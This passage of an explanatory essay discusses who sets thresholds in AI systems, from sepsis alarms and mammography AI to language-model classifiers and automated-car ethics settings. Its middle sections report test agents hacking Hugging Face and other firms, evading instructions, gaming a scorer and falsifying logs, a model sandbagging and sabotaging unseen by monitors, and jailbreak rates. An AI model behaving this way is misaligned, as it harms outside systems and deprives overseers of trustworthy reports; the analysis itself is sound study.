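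The best threshold also depends on how many patients the staff can check. Suppose a response team can see ten patients a shift. A low threshold flags 20 patients, four of them septic, and a higher one flags ten, three of them septic. If the team responds to alerts in the order they arrive, it will find an average of two septic patients with the low threshold and three with the higher one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) makes this argument mathematically and applies it to Epic's scores at NewYork-Presbyterian. It concludes that thresholds chosen without regard to staff capacity are suboptimal, and that a model that ranks patients more accurately can do less good when capacity is limited.

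These studies measure the number of alerts much better than they measure alert fatigue. None of them shows how much less often nurses respond as alerts become more frequent, and a committee would need to know that to estimate the harm done by one more false alarm. Hospitals that log nurses' responses, as San Diego does, could find this out from their own records.

### A software upgrade that tripled recalls

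In breast screening, an AI system can score each mammogram for signs of cancer, and the threshold determines which women it would recall for further tests. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a study led by Clarisse de Vries, tested one commercial product on past images from 55,916 women. At the preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 48.3% of women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Recalibrating the threshold reduced the AI's figure to 13.0%.

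An upgrade to the software on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, because it changed the images while the AI and its threshold stayed the same. The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the AI would have recalled 91.4% of the women whose cancers the service had found at screening, and 34.1% of those with *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings.

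Change control is harder here because the upgrade came from the maker of the imaging equipment, which may have no role in setting the AI's threshold. A rule requiring only the AI vendor to announce its updates would not have covered it. The screening service is most likely to know about both products, so it should treat an equipment upgrade as a change to the AI's threshold. Recalibration requires the service's images and outcomes and the AI vendor's knowledge of how the score works, so they need to do it together.

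Later studies suggest that this problem occurs elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services, and the system found more cancers than the first human reader. In a subsequent silent trial at 12 sites, where the system ran on new cases without affecting care, its scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI still not ready for routine use in mammography* describes another silent trial, on 9,547 cases, in which the AI would have recalled 13.6% of women, compared with 3.2% for the human readers. A silent trial lets a service find such a gap before it sends hundreds of healthy women for more tests.

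Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine helps to a limited extent. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026), separate thresholds for three types reduced the number of mammograms the AI flagged by nearly a third while maintaining or improving the cancer detection rate. The AI would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the radiologists' joint review as the existing process did.

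### Trials that fixed the rule in advance

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested a preset rule in live screening, whereas the studies of past images show how a threshold would have performed. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination. In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Recall rates were 2.1% with AI and 1.9% without, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

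A follow-up in 2026 found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that fewer readings did not cause more cancers to be missed. The trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, so it supports the rule only on that equipment. Given the Scottish experience with a software upgrade, a service with different machines would be unwise to copy the cut-off without testing it locally.

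A larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the study was not randomised. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with it and 38.3 without it. These results agree with MASAI's, but radiologists may have used the AI more for some groups of women than others, which could explain part of the difference between results with and without it.

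In both studies a radiologist decided whether to recall each woman, so a threshold that flagged too many women would mainly have wasted radiologists' time. The recall rates of 13% to 48% in the silent tests are for an AI acting alone. A service that let the software recall women directly would need to choose its threshold much more carefully.

### What these studies cannot show about patients

None of the Epic studies shows whether any threshold saved lives. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to measure effects on deaths, and Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess those effects. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham, no clinician saw the alerts, so the alerts could not have helped patients.

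Research on sepsis alerts in general is more encouraging. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. But most research of this kind is not randomised. Only six of the 36 studies in another review, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, were randomised trials. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with staff training and new treatment rules, so comparing death rates before and after can't separate their effects. Even a perfect trial comparing an alert with no alert would not show whether a threshold of 14 is better than one of 25.

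Live alerts also distort measurements of a model's accuracy. The usual research definition counts a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore turn a false alarm into a recorded case of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. An alert that prevents sepsis has the opposite effect, because the correct warning is then counted as a false alarm. A hospital usually can't tell which effect is larger. Wong and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when version 2 replaced version 1, but version 1 had already been sending alerts at those sites and may already have affected that rate.

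Testing the model silently avoids both distortions, so it is the best way to measure accuracy at a given threshold. To learn which threshold is best for patients, a health system with many hospitals could randomly assign each hospital one of two reasonable thresholds and compare deaths, unnecessary antibiotics and response times. This is easier to justify than switching the alarm off for some patients, because the alarm would still cover every patient.

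### Which hospitals test their models

US hospitals report more local testing than before, but many still don't do it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* analysed national survey data on hospitals that use machine learning. In 2023, 62.6% said they had evaluated the accuracy of all or most of their models, and 45% said they had checked for bias. In 2024, these figures rose to 70.7% and 56.9%, and 58.1% said they monitored their models after installation.

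These figures probably overstate how many hospitals have tested a threshold. The hospitals reported on themselves, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey asks each hospital what proportion of its predictive models it has evaluated on its own data. A hospital could truthfully answer "all" after checking only each model's overall accuracy at the vendor's suggested threshold.

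Hospitals with fewer resources tend to test less. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Most hospitals with predictive models get them from the company that supplies their records system, so a poorer independent hospital may be running the same alarm as Michigan with nobody to check it.

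A small hospital would struggle to measure its sepsis alarm's sensitivity, even with a good analyst. With 2,000 admissions a year and sepsis in 3% of them, it sees 60 cases. If the alarm catches 36, the measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 71%. After a year, the hospital still could not tell whether the alarm catches more than half of sepsis cases. Comparing two thresholds, or detecting a difference between groups of patients, would take even longer.

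### Local, vendor or national setting

The case for letting each hospital choose its own threshold is strong. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across four health systems, so any single national number would have been badly wrong for at least one of them. Only the hospital knows how many nurses are on duty and what else they would be doing. Michigan could pause its alerts in the first weeks of the pandemic because it controlled them itself.

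The vendor has data from hundreds of hospitals and the staff to analyse them, while small hospitals often have neither. It can also see when many customers' alert rates jump after an update. However, a vendor has an interest in a threshold that makes its product look good, and it does not have to do the extra work that results. Dividing the job between vendor and hospital can also make it unclear who is responsible for the threshold, as Epic's response to the Michigan study shows. Epic recommended a range, the researchers tested a value inside it, and Epic then said that choosing the threshold was the hospital's responsibility.

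A national body can compare products and versions in a way that neither can. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a test of two versions of one product on the cases that Britain's screening programme uses to check its human readers. A scheme like this could test every update once, before it reached any clinic. Clinics would still need local checks, because the test sets contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, and a fixed set of images can't show the effect of upgrading a clinic's own machine. A British trial of several breast-screening algorithms should provide better evidence on which products work across different sites. According to the University of Glasgow, the trial was planned to include 660,000 women and start in autumn 2025.

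The evidence favours letting each hospital choose its own threshold, while requiring the vendor to provide what most hospitals can't produce themselves. The vendor should supply a starting threshold, the sensitivity and alert rate it produced at named types of hospital, and software for running the model without showing its results to clinicians. Cardoso and colleagues recommend this kind of site-specific check in radiology, partly because it lets a hospital compare thresholds before using one on patients. Within a few weeks, even a small hospital can count how many patients each threshold would flag and rule out any threshold that would flag more than its staff could handle. To assess sensitivity and bias, it should rely on pooled results from similar hospitals, which the vendor or a public body would have to collect and publish.

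## Developers' reports on the settings of general-purpose AI models

A hospital can test a sepsis alarm by running it silently on its own patients and counting the alerts at each threshold. A company that builds a product on another developer's language model has less information, because the developer controls several of the most important settings and seldom publishes their values. Most of what the public knows about these settings comes from developers' own accounts of what went wrong.

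### Seven settings and who can change them

A language model becomes an *agent* when software connects it to tools, such as a web browser, and lets it work through many steps by itself. Its behaviour then depends partly on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation or task. It also depends on *safety classifiers*, separate models that score requests and answers and block those above a threshold. The table shows who can usually change each setting when the developer hosts the model.

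| Setting | Developer | Business customer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes it for its own products | Writes it for its own product | Can add preferences |
| Classifier threshold | Sets it | Rarely | No |
| Classifiers on or off | Decides | Only by special agreement | No |
| Tools and network access | Sets them for its own products | Sets them for its own agents | Can grant or refuse some |
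| Time and spending limits | Sets the ceiling | Can set lower limits | Can sometimes choose how long the model works |
| Points where a human must approve | Supplies the mechanism and the default | Chooses which actions need approval | Answers the requests; can often turn them off |
| Share of activity monitored | Decides for its own servers | Decides for its own records | No |

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own machines also gets the powers in the developer's column.

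A developer can also set values for individual users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released that September, so that it can make the model refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A security researcher whom OpenAI flagged by mistake would have a stricter model than a colleague with the same subscription, and might not know why.

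How well approval points work depends on the person approving. If an agent asks for approval fifty times an hour, its user will probably start dismissing the requests without reading them, as nurses do with frequent alarms. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks any action that needs extra permissions and then blocks it or asks the user. OpenAI recommends the mode, but customers choose whether to use it.

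### Flattery and unauthorised prompts in 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI released the update because it had no launch test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version.

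Two days after the launch, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The training signal and the launch rule were both at fault, since the rule let favourable ratings outweigh the testers' doubts. OpenAI said it would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

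Staff can edit a system prompt in minutes, which makes it useful in an emergency but easy to misuse. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. Users noticed within hours. In a statement on X, xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers round the clock.

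In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI attributed this to an update to the code that fed the bot its instructions. The update, which was live for 16 hours, brought back old lines, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Change control over a prompt therefore has to cover all the text that reaches the model, whichever file or program it comes from. Publishing the prompt, as xAI promised in May, achieves little unless somebody compares it with what the bot actually receives.

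### Three tests with the classifiers off

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems. They usually switch off the classifiers, because otherwise the result would partly measure the classifiers. This is reasonable, but it removes a safeguard, so the network settings and monitoring become more critical. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents being tested had acted against real systems or people outside the test.

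| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network setting | No direct internet, but access to a shared internal service that offered an indirect route | Supposed to be off, actually on | On |
| Who set it | OpenAI | Anthropic and a test partner, through a misunderstanding | AISI, deliberately |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, searching old records | AISI's general security monitoring |
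| Delay | 11 days from internet access to the alert that led OpenAI to the breach | About three months for the earliest case | Up to three days |

The OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the test, and on 20 July they connected it with the attack.

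OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the tests. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet where the rules forbade it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of cyber test, but on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, responders took the shared service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions, and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair. The monitor worked in June, but OpenAI had no rule requiring staff to stop a run when it raised an alert.

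In June, activity continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they get a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert. It has tightened network access, required stronger isolation for high-risk work, and extended monitoring to training and testing. In a separate August statement, OpenAI said it was still holding back many research workloads until they met the new security rules.

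OpenAI gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its customers get, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the unauthorised activity. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. When an agent cannot solve a task, its computing budget determines how long it spends looking for a way round the rules.

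Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler error. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the machines did. The model therefore mistook real companies for part of the exercise and gained access to the systems of three, in one case reaching several hundred rows of live data. Nuclear operators found the same kind of mismatch when they compared their calibration procedures with the engineering calculations. Evaluation staff could easily have done a surveillance test before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

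Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs, stopped its cyber tests on the first day, and by the second had found the three incidents, which involved six runs. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had noticed anything. Anthropic says it will monitor test records continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. That is plausible for much of what happened, but one of its models identified a target as real and continued the attack.

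AISI's case is different because no one had misconfigured the network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on and the classifiers off, as was common practice. It ran one challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents reused material left by earlier ones, so the runs weren't independent and the comparison between models is rough. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert.

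AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Ordinary change control would not have prompted a review, because the setting never changed. A more capable model could do more with the same access, just as the same alarm threshold has different effects in a sicker population. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

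All three organisations think that better instructions would have helped. OpenAI reports that its production prompt and surrounding software can cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though this result comes from preliminary experiments designed after the incident. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. Such instructions are easy to add and need not hide a model's abilities. However, they are a weak safeguard on their own, since OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about the one permitted way to solve each task and worked hard to get around them.

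### What outsiders were able to check

For an outside investigation, OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt confirm that the classifiers were intentionally off for GPT-5.6 Sol. They attribute about 95% of the agents involved to an internal research model and the rest to Sol.

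Wijk and colleagues did not check how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say their scope was 26 June to 13 July, but that they focused mostly on the final week. The decisions to let the tests continue on 27 June and to fix and restart them after 5 July therefore got much less outside scrutiny than the attack did. The account of who noticed what, and when, still comes largely from OpenAI.

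OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded from their narrow review that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also found that agents had falsified some recorded actions, on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if the monitors use a different record from the one the agents falsified, but anyone who relies on those monitors should want to know which record they use.

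The reviewers acknowledge weaknesses in their review. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although they report that they disclosed any important removals. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for access like the NTSB's. In the Tempe case, the NTSB could examine Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the last six seconds before the crash. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned remedies address the root cause.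 METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic and AISI were still discussing reviews with METR when they published their accounts, so those accounts also began as self-reports.

### The price of a classifier threshold

A classifier that blocks dangerous requests faces the same trade-off as a sepsis alarm, and it also adds to computing costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attack by human testers but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It added 23.7% to computing costs, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor, reports that *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers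 and 4.4% of the time with them.

Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 jailbreak attempts a day. If the classifiers performed at those rates, they would stop about 82 attempts that would otherwise have succeeded and refuse 38,000 harmless requests, or about 470 for each attempt stopped. That many refusals would be justified if the attempts sought help with a biological weapon but not if they sought rude jokes, so a developer should choose a separate threshold for each kind of harm. The ratio also depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows exactly. With ten attempts a day instead of 100, the classifiers would refuse about 4,700 harmless requests for each attempt stopped.

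Anthropic's next version, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, uses a cheap classifier to screen all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. OwnYourAI, another vendor, published figures for four designs that appear to come from the same work:

| Design | Computing overhead (last generation = 100) | Refusals on ordinary traffic | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 queries |
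|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Cheap screen, then expensive check | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

These figures are second-hand, but they are consistent with the paper's reported 0.05% refusal rate and fortyfold saving over the classifier that reads the whole exchange. Most of the gains came from better design, which can improve safety, cost and convenience together. The last step involved a trade-off, since refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while the rate of serious weaknesses fell by about two-fifths. At 10 million requests a day, that increase is 1,400 more refusals daily.

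The two-stage design also adds a setting that is easy to overlook, the threshold at which the first classifier passes an exchange to the second. The second classifier, which costs more to run, checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. If the first catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the system stops 85.5%. Raising the first threshold to save money can lower that figure even if the second stage's blocking threshold stays the same.

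After 1,700 hours of testing, no attack had drawn answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's, but an attack could have worked on three of the eight without contradicting that result. NeuralTrust lists the old 4.4% and the new 0.005 per 1,000 queries in one row as if they were the same measure, but the first is the share of attacks that succeeded and the second is how often testers found a serious weakness. Everyone who wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* works at Anthropic, so an approver should ask for an outside test that reports both error rates at several thresholds, as the National Physical Laboratory's did for face matching.

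### Watching the model from inside

Part of the saving came from *linear probes*. As a language model processes text, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Developers set the weights by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers.

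Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, which excludes most business customers. After retraining the model, a developer has to refit the probe's weights and reset its threshold. Probes may also raise needless alarms, as the internal detector did in the chest X-ray study by Badea and colleagues.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, a second model reads that text for signs of deception or sabotage. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because those agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made it after improving its methods in light of the incident.

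Astra may be harder to monitor this way. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. Forkast reports scores for that control of 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to hide, and that it found no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text.

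The decline makes another of OpenAI's figures harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, the flags will halve even if both models misbehave equally often. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and its monitors check actions as well as reasoning, so the improvement may well be real. But the flag rate can serve as a safety performance indicator only if someone measures what share of staged misbehaviour the monitor catches for each new model.

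OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring to cover all of Astra's tool use in products for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. Wider coverage can offset lower sensitivity until coverage reaches 100%, after which any further loss of sensitivity reduces the total misbehaviour caught. For example, a monitor that covers half of all activity and catches 80% of the misbehaviour in that half catches 40% overall, the same as one that covers everything and catches 40%.

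Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that some outside experts are more worried about how competitors will respond. Astra can do more of its processing without writing anything down, and these experts fear that its design will encourage competitors to go further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Customers cannot restore readable reasoning by changing a setting, so developers have to decide before training whether a model's reasoning will be readable.

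### Pairing risk with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes a way to match safeguards to a model's abilities. A *key risk indicator* measures how dangerous the model could be, for example by its score on a test of cyberattack skills. A *key control indicator* measures how well a safeguard works, for example by the share of staged attacks that a monitor catches. The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, then sets thresholds for both indicators together. If the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must meet its threshold, or the developer has to hold back the model.

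For example, a developer might decide that once a model completes 30% of a set of difficult attacks, the monitor must catch at least 95% of staged misuse. If the next model completes 45% and the monitor catches 85%, the developer can see that the monitor falls short before anyone has been hurt. The proposal is meant for cases like Astra, whose cyber skills reached the level that OpenAI calls Critical while its reasoning became less readable. Under paired indicators, OpenAI would have to show that its other controls compensated for this decline, in a form that an outsider could check, perhaps as part of a safety case.

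The thresholds are hard to justify because nobody has good data on how much real-world harm follows from a test score of 30%, or how much harm a 95% detection rate prevents. Linking them to the tolerated risk is therefore largely a matter of expert judgement. A developer that chooses both thresholds can also choose a pair that it already meets. Even so, a written pair is easier to challenge than a general assurance that safeguards are adequate, and with one in place AISI would have had to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

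The 2026 incidents happened during the tests that supply the risk indicator, so a developer must decide how tightly to contain a test before it has the score. It has to set the network limits, time budget and stopping rule for the most capable model it might plausibly have built, and relax them only after seeing the results.

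## Arguments and surveys on who should choose a setting

The organisations that ran the 2026 cyber tests chose their own network settings, although outsiders such as Hugging Face bore part of the risk. Whether they should have had that power depends partly on knowledge, since whoever chooses a value has to know what it does. It also depends on authority, because most thresholds and margins affect how harm is divided between people, and even someone who fully understands a system may have no right to decide who gets hurt.

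### The case for each chooser

The cost-ratio rule shows how a chooser's own interests can shift a setting even when no one is careless or dishonest. Suppose a missed sepsis case does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the best threshold is 5%. The hospital bears the whole burden of a false alarm, in nurses' time, but perhaps only half the harm of a miss, and the patient's family bears the rest. If the hospital counts only its own share, it treats a miss as 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm and sets the threshold at about 9.5%. Among the 1,000 invented patients used earlier, that means 20 missed cases instead of 13.

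That is the main worry about leaving the choice to the deployer. The argument in favour is that the deployer knows its own patients, streets and staff, and American health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. But the deployer may not understand the product. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, writes that several police forces appeared to him not to fully understand AI tools they had bought or were seeking to buy, according to Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement issues, welcomes centralization*.

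The developer knows the product best because it has seen the failures in testing and can compare sites. But it also profits from use, and customers dislike a car that brakes for shadows or a chatbot that refuses harmless questions, so it has a reason to make the system less cautious. Its interests can also favor more caution. An alarm maker that fears lawsuits over misses, but pays little for nurses' wasted time, might bear half the cost of a miss and a tenth of the cost of a false alarm. It would then prefer a threshold of about 1%.

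Users often share the danger, so a driver has good reason to want a safe car. But a driver who follows closely gets all of the time saved, while a crash could hurt the people in the car ahead too. Users also know things nobody else does, such as whether a child is on board that day.

An oversight body can claim to act for everyone, but it usually depends on others for data. The ICO, for example, heard about police chiefs' reversal on the face-match threshold more than a year late. In its 2025 consultation, the Home Office proposed that Parliament, ministers, oversight bodies and the police should share "the burden of threshold setting and decision making". In context, "threshold" seems to mean how strong the justification for using the technology must be, so a law could follow the proposal and still let the police set the minimum similarity score for a match. Gikay (2026), responding to the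 consultation, suggests keeping internal police authorisation but adding independent authorisation for specified deployments that need closer scrutiny, which would spare the oversight body thousands of routine decisions.

The people exposed to a risk have the best moral claim to a say in the setting, but they usually have the least power over it. *Beyond face value* (2019), a survey report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, found that nearly half of the British public thought they should be able to consent to facial recognition or opt out of it. But individual consent can't decide most settings, because a pedestrian can't negotiate with each approaching car, and people wanted by the police would opt out of facial recognition. The people exposed also don't all want the same thing. A higher face-match threshold helps protect people who resemble a burglar from being misidentified, but it also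 makes the burglar more likely to go unidentified, which hurts the victim.

Representing the people affected is more practical than getting their consent. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a research project, calls for the planned British regulator to have a standing public advisory function from the start. It adds that a commitment to independent regulation means accepting that the regulator will refuse some uses. A public panel could weigh the victim's interest against the stranger's if it had the error rates.

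### Ethics settings in automated cars

The most explicit scholarly debate over who should choose a setting concerns rare accidents in which an automated car can't avoid harming someone. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger decide in advance, using a hypothetical control with three modes. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passenger to save others, in egoistic mode it sacrifices others to save its passenger, and in impartial mode it minimises the number of deaths.

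The proposal also includes a continuous version, because real crashes involve probabilities. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get the remainder. Suppose the passenger chooses 0.6, leaving 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car takes the lower risk and swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of going straight would fall to 0.28 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

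The knob therefore sets the relative weight of harm to the passenger and harm to the pedestrian, much as an alarm threshold reflects the relative weight of false alarms and missed events. At a setting of 0.6, the car puts the passenger at risk only when the pedestrian's danger is more than 1.5 times the passenger's. Such a weight could matter far more often in ordinary driving than in life-or-death dilemmas, for example in determining how far a car moves towards oncoming traffic to give a cyclist room.

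Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob partly on legal grounds. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life may be able to plead necessity. An engineer who programs the same choice is in no danger, so the defence may not be available, and it would be especially doubtful if the program killed several people to save one. The knob returns the choice to someone whose life is at stake. But necessity normally requires a present danger, and the passenger may have turned the knob days earlier, which weakens the argument. Contissa and colleagues claim only that the defence may apply, and they accept that the passenger could still owe compensation.

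They also warn against leaving the choice to manufacturers. Passengers buy the cars, so competition would favour cars that protect passengers at pedestrians' expense.

Gogoll and Müller argue that personal settings have the same flaw. They think drivers would end up in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off than if all had cooperated. The table illustrates this with invented annual risks of death per million, giving driver A's risk first and driver B's second. Choosing the self-protecting setting lowers a driver's own risk by 1 and raises the other driver's by 3.

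| | B chooses impartial | B chooses self-protecting |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses impartial | 4, 4 | 7, 3 |
| A chooses self-protecting | 3, 7 | 6, 6 |

Drivers A and B are each safer with the self-protecting setting, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose it and face a risk of 6, when they would have faced a risk of 4 if both had chosen the setting that minimises harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that making the harm-minimising setting mandatory is in everyone's interest, even though it will sometimes sacrifice the driver.

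An alternative to banning the choice is to charge more for the egoistic setting, which Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to do. If drivers would pay £2 a year to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, an extra premium above £2 would deter them from choosing that setting, and £6 would match the harm to others. But wealthy drivers could then buy priority over pedestrians, which many people would find worse than the original problem.

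Another reply is that mandating the impartial setting may deter people from using automated cars. Suppose the annual risk of death is 40 per million for people who drive themselves, 20 with self-protecting automated cars and 18 with impartial ones. The mandate saves two lives per million, but if it leads more than about 9% of people to keep driving themselves, total deaths rise.

Some evidence supports this worry. Contissa and colleagues summarise online surveys that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in June 2015. Participants approved of cars that minimise the death toll, but they preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers, and most seemed to disapprove of a law imposing the impartial setting. People in the position shown in the table would answer this way. However, almost nobody in 2015 had ridden in an automated car, so these answers are weak evidence of what participants would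 buy.

Some authors reject ethics settings altogether. Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, objected early to adjustable ones, while conceding that the dilemmas involved have no clearly right answer. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against both personal and mandatory settings, on grounds of duty and consequences. But a car without an ethics setting still needs rules for braking and steering, and those rules distribute risk. Uber's one-second pause protected people from needless emergency stops but increased the risk to anyone actually in the car's path, even if nobody at Uber thought of it as an ethics setting. Legislators have also found the subject hard. Germany passed an act on autonomous driving in 2021, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes its treatment of these dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

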